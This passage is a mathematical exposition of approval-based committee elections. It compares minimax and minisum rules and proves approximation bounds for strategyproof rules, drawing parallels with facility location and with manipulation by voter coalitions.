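An election that traps a search with one-member swaps is easy to construct. It has k good candidates, k bad candidates and k − 1 others, with k at least 3. Each voter approves all but one of the good candidates, exactly one bad candidate, and all but one of the others, with one voter for every such combination.

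The k good candidates form a committee at distance k from every voter, which is the minimum. The k bad candidates form a committee at distance 3k − 4 from every voter, since each voter approves 2k − 2 candidates and only one of them is on that committee. If any bad member is replaced, some voter who approved that member does not approve the replacement. She then approves no one on the committee and is at distance 3k − 2. Every swap therefore increases the maximum distance, so a local search that starts from the bad committee stays there. That committee's maximum distance is 3 − 4/k times the minimum, or 2.9 times with 40 seats.

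Allowing larger swaps does not solve the problem. If each voter leaves out two good candidates and two of the others instead of one, no swap of up to two members helps, and the ratio is 3 − 6/k. The starting point matters more in this example. The good candidates have the most approvals, so a search that begins with the minisum committee starts at the optimum. A random start is also very unlikely to land on the one bad committee, which helps explain why such local optima did not appear in the simulations.

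Exact solvers have since become a serious alternative for elections of this size. The integer programs of Ponce and colleagues for the c largest distances give minimax when c = 1, and they found the optimum in random elections with up to 60 candidates. With 60 candidates and 30 seats, there are about 10^17 possible committees, too many to check one by one. These tests also used random ballots, and a solver may take far longer on a hard election. But a solver that finishes proves its committee is optimal, which local search can't do.

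## Strategyproof rules and their guarantee of about three times the optimum

A voter can manipulate the linear program of Caragiannis and colleagues, and no approximation scheme can be strategyproof. LeGrand and colleagues found a much cruder rule that is strategyproof. It uses only one voter's ballot, yet no voter is farther than 3·OPT from the committee it selects.

### One voter decides

The organisers name one voter, the dictator, before anyone votes, and the rule elects a k-completion of her ballot. If she approves fewer than k candidates, they all win, and the remaining seats go to other candidates in a fixed order, such as alphabetical. If she approves more than k, the first k of them in that order win.

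Nobody can gain by lying, because the dictator already gets a committee of size k that is as close to her ballot as possible, and the other voters' ballots have no effect.

To bound the ratio, let P_j be the dictator's ballot, K the elected committee and K* a minimax committee. Applying the triangle inequality twice gives, for any voter i,

d(K, P_i) ≤ d(K, P_j) + d(P_j, K*) + d(K*, P_i).

The last two terms are at most OPT, because K* is within OPT of every ballot. The first term is also at most OPT, because no committee of size k, including K*, is closer to P_j than K is. The sum is therefore at most 3·OPT.

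The first term equals the difference between k and the number of candidates the dictator approves. If she approves exactly k candidates, this term is zero and the ratio falls to 2. In the free-size version, the term is always zero because her ballot can be the committee.

The same difference appears in facility location, where the task is to place a facility, such as a fire station, so that nobody is too far from it. *Strategyproof Approximation Mechanisms for Location on Networks* (2009) places the facility at the position of one agent, the dictator, and gets a ratio of 2. *Mechanism Design for Facility Location Games with Candidate Locations* (2020) allows only certain sites, chooses the one nearest to the dictator, and gets a ratio of 3. The additional OPT in the bound accounts for the distance from the dictator's position to the chosen site.

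The proof uses the committee size only to show that K* is permitted, so it also works with other restrictions on the committee. LeGrand and colleagues mention quotas for particular groups and a requirement that exactly one of two named candidates wins. The rule is still fast if the permitted committee closest to a given ballot is easy to find.

The choice of dictator must not depend on the ballots. A dictator whose ballot has exactly k names gives a ratio of 2, but a rule that picks the first such voter is not strategyproof. Suppose there are two seats and the ballots are {a, b, c} and {d, e}. The second voter becomes dictator, and {d, e} is at distance 5 from the first voter's ballot. If the first voter drops c, she becomes dictator and gets {a, b}, at distance 1 from her true ballot.

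Drawing the dictator by lot before the vote gives every voter the same chance of being chosen. Whoever is drawn, no voter gains by lying, and the approximation ratio of 3 still holds.

### An election that reaches the ratio of 3

Suppose there are two seats and six candidates, a to f. The dictator approves nobody, and the only other voter approves {c, d, e, f}.

| Voter | Ballot | Distance from {a, b} | Distance from {c, d} |
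|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator | none | 2 | 2 |
| Other voter | c, d, e, f | 6 | 2 |
| Maximum | | 6 | 2 |

Every pair is at distance 2 from the dictator's empty ballot, so every pair is a k-completion, and the alphabetical tie-break selects {a, b}. OPT is 2, so the ratio is 3. The ratio is also 3 with k seats if the other voter approves 2k candidates who come after the first k in the order, because her distance is then 3k and OPT is k.

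The example also works when the dictator prefers some candidates to others. If she approves {a, b, c, d}, then {a, b} and {c, d} are again equally good for her, and the other voter is still at distance 6 from one and 2 from the other.

In both cases, another committee would have suited the dictator just as well and the other voter far better. The rule reaches its worst ratio because it breaks the dictator's ties without using any other ballot.

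### Letting other voters break the dictator's ties

Caragiannis and colleagues refine the rule by putting the voters in a fixed order, with the dictator first. The refined rule starts with all committees of size k and keeps those closest to voter 1. Among these it keeps those closest to voter 2, and so on to voter n. If several committees remain, a fixed order of the candidates breaks the tie. In the example above, the second voter now breaks the tie, and {c, d} wins.

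The rule does not have to list any committees. It gives each candidate a the score

sc(a) = z_a(1)·2^(n−1) + z_a(2)·2^(n−2) + … + z_a(n)·1,

where z_a(i) is 1 if voter i approves a and 0 otherwise, and elects the k candidates with the highest scores. An approval from one voter is worth more than the approvals of all later voters together, since 2^(n−i) is greater than 2^(n−i−1) + … + 1. Candidates approved by voter 1 therefore come before all others, voter 2 orders the candidates within each of those two groups, and so on.

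After each voter's turn, candidates in the top groups are guaranteed seats and those in the bottom groups can't win any. At most one group is still competing for the remaining seats, and the next voter can influence only that group. An honest ballot elects as many of her approved candidates from that group as the remaining seats allow. Later voters can't reduce that number, so she has no reason to lie.

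In the four-voter election from the first section, with two seats and ballots {a, b, e}, {a, b}, {a, b, c, d} and {c, d, e}, the result depends heavily on the order:

| Order of voters | Score of a and b | Score of c and d | Score of e | Elected | Maximum distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 14 | 3 | 9 | {a, b} | 5 |
| 1, 4, 2, 3 | 11 | 5 | 12 | {a, e} | 4 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 7 | 12 | 9 | {c, d} | 5 |

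No order produces a minimax committee. Every minimax committee has one member from {a, b} and one from {c, d}, with a maximum distance of 3. Since a and b always have equal scores, as do c and d, the rule could choose such a committee only if all four candidates tied, which never happens.

The refined rule is still close to a dictatorship. If voter 1 approves exactly k candidates, no other ballot affects the result. Otherwise, each ballot that narrows the choice removes at least one candidate from the group still competing, so at most m − 1 ballots can narrow it. In the Game Theory Society's election, with 24 candidates, that limit is 23 of the 161 ballots.

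The rule would no longer be strategyproof if it broke the dictator's ties by choosing the completion with the smallest maximum distance from all the ballots, although this may seem fairer. If the dictator approved nobody, the rule would become an exact minimax election. If she joined the three voters from the second section, with ballots {a, b}, {b, c} and {b}, one of the first two could gain by lying, just as before.

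### Why Pareto-efficiency gives a better ratio

A committee is Pareto-efficient if no other committee of the same size is closer to some voter and no farther from any other. The refined rule always elects such a committee. Suppose it elected K although K′ was closer to some voters and no farther from the rest. Take the first voter in the order who is closer to K′. Earlier voters are equally far from both committees, so K′ was still available when her turn came, and the rule would have dropped K.

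Caragiannis and colleagues prove that every Pareto-efficient rule has an approximation ratio of at most 3 − 2/(k + 1). This bound is 2 for one seat, 7/3 for two and about 2.85 for twelve. In the proof, K is the elected committee and O is a minimax committee. If K is minimax, the bound holds immediately, so the proof assumes it is not.

If OPT is at least k + 1, the sizes of the committees are enough. Two committees of size k differ on at most 2k candidates, so for every voter i,

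d(K, P_i) ≤ d(K, O) + d(O, P_i) ≤ 2k + OPT.

Dividing by OPT gives a ratio of at most 1 + 2k/OPT, which is at most 1 + 2k/(k + 1) = 3 − 2/(k + 1).

If OPT is at most k, some voter j must be closer to K than to O. Otherwise every voter would be at least as close to O as to K, and the voter farthest from K, whose distance from K is greater than OPT, would be strictly closer to O. K would then not be Pareto-efficient.

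Voter j must in fact be closer to K by at least 2. Her distances from any two committees of size k have the same parity, so they cannot differ by exactly 1. Since d(O, P_j) is at most OPT, d(K, P_j) is at most OPT − 2. Voter j can now play the dictator's part in the earlier argument:

d(K, P_i) ≤ d(K, P_j) + d(P_j, O) + d(O, P_i) ≤ 3·OPT − 2.

The ratio is at most 3 − 2/OPT. Because OPT is at most k, the ratio is also at most 3 − 2/k, which is slightly better than the lemma's bound. Subtracting 1/OPT instead of 2/OPT would give only 3 − 1/k, which is too weak to prove the lemma for any k above 1.

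When OPT is greater than k, the proof doesn't use Pareto-efficiency, because every committee of size k meets the bound. The lemma therefore restricts a rule only in elections where some committee of size k is within distance k of every voter.

Minimax committees are not always Pareto-efficient. Suppose there are two seats, one voter approves nobody and another approves {c, d}. The committee {a, c} is minimax, because the first voter is at distance 2 from every pair, but {c, d} would reduce the second voter's distance from 2 to 0.

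Brams and colleagues make the same point about the free-size version, but their example does not support it. The ballots are 110, 101, 010 and 001, and half the voters approve each candidate. All eight committees therefore have the same total distance from the ballots, so none can be closer to one voter without being farther from another. The ballots 1100, 0011 and 1010 would have supported the point. The empty committee 0000 is at distance 2 from all three and is minimax, but 1010 is just as close to the first two voters and matches the third exactly.

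### Minisum needs no dictator

Minisum is Pareto-efficient however it breaks ties. It elects a committee with the smallest total distance to the voters, so any committee that is closer to one voter must be farther from another. Minisum's ratio is therefore also at most 3 − 2/(k + 1).

It is strategyproof too if a fixed order of the candidates, chosen before the vote, breaks all ties. To see why, start from any false ballot and correct it one name at a time:

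- Adding a candidate she approves moves that candidate up the ranking and leaves the others in the same order. Either the committee stays the same or this candidate replaces one of its members.
- Removing a candidate she doesn't approve moves that candidate down. Either the committee stays the same or someone else takes this candidate's seat.

Neither correction can reduce the number of her approved candidates who win, so the honest ballot does at least as well as the false one. The argument is simpler without a size limit, as Brams and colleagues show, because her vote on one candidate does not affect the others.

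Minisum can fail to be strategyproof if ties are broken arbitrarily. Caragiannis and colleagues give the example of two seats and the ballots {a, b}, {b, c} and {b}. Candidate b wins a seat, and a and c tie for the other with one approval each. Suppose the tie goes to a. If voter 2 casts {c} instead of {b, c}, b still wins and a and c still tie, but a tie-breaking method that depends on the ballots might now pick c, giving voter 2 both of her candidates. A fixed order of candidates prevents this because it breaks the tie the same way both times. A lottery is also safe if it draws the order without regard to the ballots.

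This makes minisum an alternative to the dictatorial rules. It has the same approximation guarantee as the refined rule, but counts every voter's approvals equally. It slightly favours candidates who come early in the tie-breaking order. It is guaranteed to resist manipulation by single voters, but not by coalitions.

Few other approval-based rules prevent manipulation by even a single voter. *Computational Aspects of Multi-Winner Approval Voting* (2014) shows that voters can manipulate satisfaction, proportional and reweighted approval voting, three rules that give less weight to voters who approve many candidates or many of the winners. Of the rules in the survey *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* (2020), only ordinary approval voting meets any of the strategyproofness conditions considered.

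### The bound is exact

Minisum can actually be as bad as 3 − 2/(k + 1). Suppose there are two seats, seven candidates and five voters:

| Ballot | Voters | Distance from {a, b} | Distance from {c, d} |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| b | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| c, d, e, f, g | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| Sum | | 11 | 15 |
| Maximum | | 7 | 3 |

Candidates a and b have two approvals each and the others have one, so minisum elects {a, b} without a tie. OPT is 3, because a voter who approves five candidates is at distance at least 3 from every pair. The ratio is 7/3, which equals the bound for k = 2.

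The fifth voter disagrees with {a, b} on all seven candidates, so no committee could have a larger maximum distance. OPT is k + 1 here, so every pair meets the lemma's bound, and the pair that minisum elects only just meets it.

For k seats, suppose each of k candidates has two supporters who approve no one else, and one more voter approves 2k + 1 other candidates. Minisum elects the k candidates with two supporters, at distance 3k + 1 from the last voter. Any k candidates from her ballot would be at distance k + 1 from every voter. The bound is therefore exact for minisum, and also for the refined serial rule, which makes the same choice if the last voter comes last in its order.

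Minisum can also do badly when the lemma restricts it. With two seats and the ballots {a, b}, {a, b} and {c, d}, it elects {a, b}, which is at distance 4 from the third voter, while {a, c} is at distance 2 from all three. The ratio is 2, which equals 3 − 2/OPT.

Later papers are sometimes unclear about which rule has which guarantee. Caragiannis, LeGrand and colleagues (2024), in *An impossibility result for strongly group-strategyproof multi-winner approval-based voting*, state that every k-completion rule has a ratio of 3 − 2/(k + 1). This fails when the dictator approves nobody, since with two seats the ratio is 3 rather than at most 7/3. Completing the dictator's ballot in a fixed order guarantees only 3, and the better ratio requires a refinement that makes the rule Pareto-efficient. The original paper by Caragiannis, Kalaitzis and Markakis correctly makes this distinction and notes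 that some versions of k-completion are not Pareto-efficient.

Amanatidis and colleagues make a similar slip about minisum, attributing its factor of 3 to LeGrand and colleagues, who proved that factor for k-completion. The factor for minisum follows from the later lemma on Pareto-efficiency.

### What minisum gives up

Minimax was meant to protect voters whom the majority would otherwise ignore, and minisum gives them little protection. *Trading Proportionality for Strategic Robustness in Multi-Winner Approval Voting* (Sinay and Gonen, 2026) shows the difference with an election in which ten voters fill five seats from nine candidates, here called a to i. The table compares minisum with a minimax committee and with the refined serial rule, which takes the voters in the order listed.

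| Voters | Ballot | Minisum {e, f, g, h, i} | Minimax {c, d, e, f, g} | Serial rule {a, b, c, d, e} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, c | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | b, c | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 and 4 | d | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 to 10 | e, f, g, h, i | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Maximum | | 7 | 5 | 8 |

Under minisum, six voters with identical ballots get every seat, and the other four have no approved winner. Minimax gives the six voters three seats and ensures that everyone has an approved winner. The serial rule favors the minority, filling four seats for the first four voters and leaving one for the other six.

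Minisum and the serial rule have the same worst-case ratio, but minisum leaves out small groups, while the serial rule can leave out a majority that comes late in the order. The ratio uses only the farthest voter's distance, so it doesn't show whether a rule leaves out one voter or six.

The guarantee is also very weak when voters disagree widely. In the Game Theory Society election, with 12 seats and an OPT of 14, it limits the maximum distance to 39. Every possible council satisfies that bound, because with only 24 candidates no distance can exceed 24.

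Minisum resists manipulation for the same reason that it neglects outliers. A ballot adds at most one approval to each candidate's total, however far the voter is from everyone else. A voter therefore gains nothing by exaggerating that distance, whereas under minimax she can.

Minisum has a better guarantee when the aim is to protect a sizeable group rather than a single voter. Amanatidis and colleagues compare it with the rule that minimises the average of the c largest distances, and show that minisum's average is at most n/c times the best possible one, or three times if that is smaller. The n/c bound has a short proof. Under the minisum committee, the c largest distances add up to at most the total distance, which is no greater than the total under any other committee. For any committee, that total is at most n/c times the sum of its own c largest distances. Minisum is therefore within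 a factor of 2 of the optimum for the worst-off half of the electorate. For the single worst-off voter, c is 1 and only the factor of 3 applies.

Peters (2021), in *Proportionality and Strategyproofness in Multiwinner Elections*, proved that no strategyproof rule also gives minorities a fair share of the seats. Even a weak form of proportional representation is incompatible with a weak form of strategyproofness.

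Sinay and Gonen therefore relax strategyproofness. They consider a cautious voter who leaves a name off her ballot only if this might help her and cannot hurt her, and ask how many other ballots she must know before she would do so. Under proportional approval voting, where a voter's first approved winner counts 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on, knowing n/k ballots can be enough. Their alternative rule gives the j-th approved winner a weight of d/(j + d − 1), which is proportional approval voting when d = 1 and approaches minisum as d grows.

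With 100 voters and ten seats, a voter who knows ten ballots can sometimes gain by lying when d = 1, while one who knows 25 never can when d = 5. But this increase in d also raises the number of voters who must share an approved candidate to be guaranteed some representation, from 10 to 50. Minisum is the extreme case: even a voter who knows every ballot cannot gain by lying, but 40 per cent of the electorate can be left with no representation.

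Peters's theorem is about shares of seats, not the distance to the farthest voter, so it leaves open whether some strategyproof rule, perhaps one that is neither proportional nor close to minisum, has a better ratio than 3 − 2/(k + 1).

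## How close to the optimum a strategyproof rule can come

Minisum and the refined serial rule are strategyproof and have an approximation ratio of at most 3 − 2/(k + 1). No strategyproof rule has a better ratio. Caragiannis and colleagues proved this lower bound for a single seat and gave a weaker one for larger committees. A short counting argument proves the full bound for larger committees.

### One seat

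Suppose there are six candidates and one seat, and two voters cast the ballots {a₁, a₂, a₃} and {a₄, a₅, a₆}. The ballots are symmetric, so we can assume that a strategyproof rule elects a₁.

If voter 1 casts {a₁} instead, a₁ must still win. Otherwise, if {a₁} were her true ballot, she would be at distance 2 from the winner and could reduce this to 0 by casting {a₁, a₂, a₃}.

| Voter | Ballot | Distance from {a₁} | Distance from {a₄} |
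|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a₁ | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | a₄, a₅, a₆ | 4 | 2 |
| Maximum | | 4 | 2 |

The rule elects a₁, which gives a maximum distance of 4, although a₄ would keep both voters within 2. The rule's approximation ratio is therefore at least 2. Since 3 − 2/(k + 1) is also 2 when k = 1, minisum is as good as any strategyproof rule for a single seat.

This argument works best with three names per ballot. It gives only 3/2 with two names and 5/3 with four.

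### The two-voter bound for larger committees

For k seats, Caragiannis and colleagues start with two voters who approve disjoint sets P₁ and P₂ of 2k candidates each. Suppose a strategyproof rule elects the committee K. At least one voter, say voter 1, approves at most k/2 members of K. Let y be the number she approves.

Now give voter 2 the ballot K. The rule must elect K again, because a voter whose true ballot is K could otherwise get exactly that committee by casting P₂. Voter 2 is then at distance 0, and voter 1 is at distance

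D = 2k + k − 2y = 3k − 2y,

which is at least 2k.

A compromise would suit voter 1 much better. If t members of K whom she doesn't approve give way to t candidates whom she does, her distance falls to D − 2t and voter 2's rises to 2t. With t as the whole number nearest to D/4, neither distance exceeds D/2 + 1. The ratio is therefore at least

D / (D/2 + 1) = 2 − 4/(D + 2) ≥ 2 − 2/(k + 1).

The formula is weak for small committees. It gives 1 for one seat, which is no restriction, and 4/3 for two. A direct argument for two seats gives a better result. Suppose voter 1 approves {a, b, c, d} and voter 2 approves {e, f, g, h}. Up to symmetry, the rule elects either one candidate from each ballot or two from voter 2's.

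| Elected committee, now also voter 2's ballot | Voter 1's distance | A better committee | Its maximum distance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a, e} | 4 | {a, b} | 2 | 2 |
| {e, f} | 6 | {a, e} | 4 | 3/2 |

The ratio is at least 3/2 in both cases. The formula gives a weaker bound because it allows for both the worst rounding of t and the smallest D, which never occur together when k = 2. Using ballots of five names instead of four raises the bound to 5/3.

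An argument that ends with one voter's ballot equal to K cannot prove a bound above 2, because OPT is at least D/2. This follows from the triangle inequality, by which any committee's distances from K and from voter 1's ballot add up to at least D. Proving a stronger bound requires an election in which no voter gets exactly the committee she voted for.

### A counting argument that closes the gap

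Caragiannis and colleagues describe an "intriguing gap" between the lower bound of 2 − 2/(k + 1) and the upper bound of 3 − 2/(k + 1) for two or more seats. A 2024 paper by Caragiannis and a partly different team restates the upper bound and gives no better lower bound for single voters. Neither paper uses the following argument, which shows that the upper bound is exact.

Suppose that some strategyproof rule has a ratio below 7/3 with two seats, three voters and 15 candidates. Let voter 1 approve only x and voter 2 approve only y. Call any of the 13 other candidates, z, blocked for voter 3 if z loses when voter 3 approves only z.

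At most four candidates can be blocked. If there were five, voter 3 could cast a ballot listing all five:

- None of them would win. If z won, a voter whose true ballot is {z} could get z elected by casting the longer ballot, although z loses when she is honest.
- Voter 3 would therefore be at distance 5 + 2 = 7 from the committee.
- Any two of the five would be at distance 3 from her ballot, and also at distance 3 from {x} and {y}. OPT would be at most 3, and the ratio at least 7/3.

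The same limit applies to voters 1 and 2, whichever single candidates the others approve. If three different candidates are drawn at random and each voter approves one of them, then given the other two voters' choices, a voter's own candidate is equally likely to be any of the remaining 13. At most four of those are blocked, so her candidate loses with probability at most 4/13. The expected number of losers among the three is then at most 12/13, which is less than one, so in some draws all three candidates must win. There are only two seats, so no such rule exists.

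For k seats, the argument uses k + 1 voters, one of whom casts a long ballot of 2k + 1 names. She is at distance 3k + 1 from the elected committee, while a committee of any k of her candidates would be within k + 1 of every voter. The ratio is then (3k + 1)/(k + 1), or 3 − 2/(k + 1). If the ratio stays below this value, at most 2k candidates can be blocked for any voter, and counting them gives a contradiction whenever there are more than 2k² + 3k candidates. For one seat, that means at least six candidates, the number in the first example.

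| Seats | Lower bound from the two-voter formula | Exact value, from counting and from minisum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (the six-candidate example gives 2) | 2 |
| 2 | 4/3 (direct calculation gives 3/2) | 7/3 |
| 5 | 5/3 | 8/3 |
| Very many | approaches 2 | approaches 3 |

These ratios are worst cases over elections of every size, and the counting argument needs many candidates. An election for 12 seats would need 325, while the Game Theory Society's had 24. A strategyproof rule may have a better ratio when there are few candidates, because a distance of 3k + 1 is impossible with fewer than 3k + 1 candidates.

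When there are five or more seats and one more candidate than seats, the best possible ratio is exactly 2, and minisum achieves it. This follows from the single-seat case, because electing a committee here means choosing one loser. Swapping approvals and disapprovals on every ballot, and winners and losers in every committee, leaves all the distances unchanged and turns the election into one with a single seat.

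### Computing time and strategyproofness

The approximation schemes run in polynomial time and come within a factor of 1 + ε of the optimum in the worst case, for any fixed ε above 0. Requiring the rule to be strategyproof raises that factor to 3 − 2/(k + 1).

More computing power can't reduce the loss caused by requiring strategyproofness. The proofs use only the definition of strategyproofness, so they apply even to a rule that checks every possible committee, and they would still hold if P equaled NP. The elections in the proofs are also computationally easy, since a good committee is obvious in each.

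The two costs also don't add up. Minisum is both fast and strategyproof, so requiring both properties costs no more than requiring strategyproofness alone.

With two or more seats, no strategyproof rule can match the linear programming algorithm's approximation ratio of 2, so any strategyproof version of that algorithm would have a worse ratio.

### Committees as locations on a hypercube

The loss from strategyproofness has a close parallel in facility location. The 2^m possible ballots are the corners of an m-dimensional hypercube, whose edges join ballots that differ on one candidate. The Hamming distance between two ballots is the number of edges on the shortest path between them. Each voter sits at the corner for her ballot, and the rule places one facility to minimize the longest distance from any voter. In the free-size version the facility can go at any corner, and in the fixed-size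 version only at corners with exactly k ones.

In ordinary facility location, an agent's favourite place is her own position, and she likes other places less the farther away they are. Such preferences are called single-peaked. Caragiannis and colleagues point out that fixing the committee size breaks this pattern, because a voter may have several equally good favourites. With three candidates and one seat, the permitted committees are 100, 010 and 001. A voter at 110 is one step from both 100 and 010, and a voter at 111 is two steps from all three.

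*Approximate mechanism design without money* (Procaccia and Tennenholtz, 2013) measures how far from optimal a strategyproof rule must be when it cannot charge or pay the participants. With payments, general techniques can make the optimal outcome strategyproof, but an election can't charge voters for getting the committee they want. In basic facility location the optimum is easy to compute, so the approximation ratio comes entirely from requiring strategyproofness.

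On a line, the best deterministic ratio is 2. Lecture slides by Nisarg Shah give a short proof of the lower bound. One agent is at 0 and another is at 1. A ratio below 2 requires the facility to be strictly between them, at some point y. If the second agent's true position were y, the facility would have to be strictly between 0 and y, so she could bring it to her own position by reporting 1. The two-voter proof for committees uses the same step, with K as voter 2's ballot.

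A dictator achieves a ratio of 2. Choosing the median agent's position does too, according to the survey *Mechanism Design for Facility Location Problems* (2021). The median minimises the sum of distances on a line, just as minisum does for committees.

*Strategyproof Approximation of the Minimax on Networks* (Alon, Feldman and colleagues, 2010) extends the lower bound to every network whose edges are continuous curves, because a small piece of any edge is a line. The hypercube of ballots has no points inside its edges, but a similar proof works for free-size committees. Suppose one voter approves nobody and another approves all m candidates. Their distances from the elected committee K add up to m, so one voter's ballot is at distance D ≥ m/2 from K. If the other voter's ballot changes to K, a strategyproof rule must elect K again, which is still at distance D from the first ballot. A committee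 halfway between the two ballots has a maximum distance of only D/2, rounded up if necessary, so the ratio approaches 2 as m grows.

Electing the dictator's own ballot is therefore the best strategyproof rule when the committee can be any size, with an approximation ratio of exactly 2. Fixing the size at k raises the best possible ratio to 3 − 2/(k + 1), which is nearly 3 for large committees.

Restricting the available sites has a similar effect on a line. *Strategy Proof Mechanisms for Facility Location at Limited Locations* (2020) proves that the best deterministic ratio rises from 2 to 3. The proof in *Mechanism Design for Facility Location Games with Candidate Locations* uses sites at 0 and 2, with one agent just to the left of 1 and the other just to the right. Suppose the rule chooses 0. If the second agent reports 3 instead, the rule must still choose 0, or she could lie to get the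 site at 2, which is closer to her. But if she really is at 3, her distance from the facility is 3, whereas the site at 2 would keep both agents within a distance of about 1.

That proof doesn't transfer directly to committees, because it relies on having only two sites, far apart. In a fixed-size election, any committee of k members can be chosen, including all the compromises between any two committees.

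### What a lottery can gain

A randomised rule uses the ballots to assign each outcome a probability, then draws an outcome from that distribution. It is strategyproof in expectation if no voter can reduce her expected distance by misreporting. Its approximation ratio compares the expected maximum distance with OPT.

On a line, a lottery reduces the best ratio from 2 to 3/2. Procaccia and Tennenholtz's rule chooses the leftmost and rightmost agents' positions with probability 1/4 each and the midpoint with probability 1/2. Either end gives a maximum distance of 2·OPT and the midpoint gives OPT, for an average of 3/2·OPT. If the leftmost agent reports a position δ farther left, the left end moves δ away from her and the midpoint moves δ/2 towards her. The midpoint is twice as likely to be chosen, so the two effects cancel.

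| Where the facility may go | Best deterministic ratio | Randomised ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere on a line | 2 | 3/2 |
| Anywhere on a circle | 2 | 3/2 |
| Anywhere on a tree | 2 | At most 2 − 2/(n + 2), but close to 2 for some trees when n is large |
| Anywhere in Euclidean space | 2 | No constant below 2 for all dimensions and all n |
| Given sites on a line | 3 | At least 2 |

The results for circles and trees are from Alon and colleagues. On a circle, their rule uses the line lottery when all agents are on one semicircle, and a different lottery otherwise. On a tree, their rule chooses each agent's position with probability 1/(n + 2) and the minimax point with probability 2/(n + 2). The tree rule is strategyproof because a false report moves the minimax point at most half as far as it moves the agent's reported position.

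Minimax committees don't have this property. In the three-voter election with ballots {a, b}, {b, c} and {b}, voter 2 can change the winner from {a, b} to {b, c} by dropping one name from her ballot. This changes her ballot by 1 and the committee by 2, so the same mixture would not deter her.

The result for Euclidean space is recent. Hastings and Ivkov (2026), in *Maximum-Cost Strategic Facility Location*, proved it by building a bad election in stages, each time splitting up the agents at a point that is far from the facility on average. A version of their method works for free-size committees:

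1. Half the voters cast a ballot P and half cast a ballot Q at distance R from it. Every outcome's distances from P and Q add up to at least R, so its expected distance from one of them, say P, is at least R/2.
2. Divide P's supporters among many new ballots. Each new ballot adds to P its own set of R candidates whom nobody has approved so far. The outcome's expected distance from P cannot fall, or one of these voters would have gained by switching.
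3. An outcome can contain a large share of many of these sets only if it is very far from P. On average, it is therefore almost R farther from the new ballots than from P, so at least one new ballot has an expected distance of nearly 3R/2. Electing P would keep everyone within R, so the ratio is at least nearly 3/2.

Repeating the last two steps from that ballot, with sets of 2R candidates, raises the bound to nearly 7/4. The next round raises it to nearly 15/8, and further rounds bring it toward 2. A lottery therefore can't improve much on a dictator in large elections without a size limit.

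Randomised strategyproof rules for fixed-size minimax committees have received little attention. Caragiannis and colleagues' bounds are for deterministic rules. The 2024 paper discusses randomised rules only for a related problem, in which agents label data points and the aim is to minimise a weighted sum of their disagreements with the result. For that problem, choosing a dictator at random gives a ratio of 3 − 2/n, while the ratio of every deterministic strategyproof rule grows with n.

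*Truthful Two-Facility Location with Candidate Locations in Metric Spaces* (Kanellopoulos and Voudouris, 2026) studies placing two different facilities at given sites, where each agent cares about one or both. On a line, drawing at random among deterministic strategyproof rules does not improve the ratio of 3 for the maximum cost, but in general metric spaces it reduces the best ratio from 5 to between 3.75 and 3.8.

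For fixed-size committees, the counting argument also applies to lotteries. Suppose there are two seats and n voters each approve one candidate, with the n candidates all different and drawn at random from a longer list. Only two candidates can win, so a voter's candidate wins with probability at most 2/n on average. So for some voter and some choice of the other ballots, the candidates she could still name each have some probability of winning if she names them, and these probabilities average at most 2/n. The five lowest therefore sum to at most 10/n.

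Suppose this voter casts a ballot listing those five candidates. Each of them can be no more likely to win than when she lists that candidate alone. Otherwise, a voter who approves only that candidate would gain by casting the longer ballot, and the rule would not be strategyproof. She therefore expects at most 10/n approved winners, so her expected distance from the outcome is at least 7 − 20/n. Electing any two of her five candidates would give an outcome within distance 3 of every voter.

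With 100 voters, the ratio of any such lottery is at least 6.8/3 (about 2.27), compared with 7/3 (about 2.33) for minisum. For k seats, the same calculation gives a bound that approaches 3 − 2/(k + 1) as the number of voters grows. A lottery could have a noticeably better guarantee than minisum only in small electorates.

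## What coalitions of voters can do

Strategyproofness protects an election only against voters who lie alone. Under a strategyproof rule, no voter can do better than to cast an honest ballot, whatever ballots the others cast. A member of a coalition can therefore gain only from her partners' lies, never from her own, so a coalition works by having its members lie to help one another.

There are two standard definitions of resistance to coalitions. Let K be the committee that a rule elects when the members of a coalition vote honestly, and K′ the committee it elects when they cast false ballots and nobody else changes theirs. The rule is weakly group-strategyproof if no coalition can ever achieve

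d(P_i, K′) < d(P_i, K) for every member i, where P_i is her true ballot.

A voting rule is weakly group-strategyproof if no coalition can cast false ballots that make every member better off. It is strongly group-strategyproof if no coalition can cast false ballots that make at least one member better off and none worse off. A coalition may consist of one voter, so each notion implies strategyproofness.

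### Trading votes under minisum

Minisum with a fixed tie-breaking order is strategyproof but not weakly group-strategyproof. Suppose there are two seats and ties are broken in the order r, s, p, q. Voter A approves {p, q, r}, B approves {p, q, s} and C approves {r, s}, so every candidate has two approvals.

| False ballots | Elected | A's approved winners | B's approved winners | C's approved winners |
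|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | {r, s} | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| A drops r | {s, p} | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B drops s | {r, p} | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| A drops r and B drops s | {p, q} | 2 | 2 | 0 |

If A and B both lie, both gain, but each voter's lie helps only the other. Either could break the deal without gaining or losing anything.

The manipulation does not require a tie. If two voters cast A's ballot, two cast B's and three cast C's, then r and s win outright with five approvals each, against four each for p and q. If the first four voters drop r and s as before, p and q win by four approvals to three.

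In some settings, a rule that no single voter can manipulate can't be manipulated by coalitions either. *Individual versus group strategy-proofness* (2010) gives conditions on voters' preferences under which this is true of every rule. Caragiannis and colleagues say it fails for committees because their size is fixed, which can leave a voter with several favourite outcomes. That can't be the whole explanation, because vote trading also works without a size limit. Suppose three voters cast {a, b}, {b, c} and {a, c}, and two others approve nobody. No candidate has a majority, so minisum elects nobody, and the outcome is at distance 2 from each of the first three ballots. If those three voters all cast {a, b, c} instead, every candidate wins with three votes out of five, and the outcome is at distance 1 from each of their original ballots.

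### Favours from a dictator

The k-completion rule, which elects a committee as close as possible to a dictator's ballot, is weakly group-strategyproof if it breaks ties in a fixed order. A coalition can't change the outcome without the dictator, and she can't get a better result by joining one.

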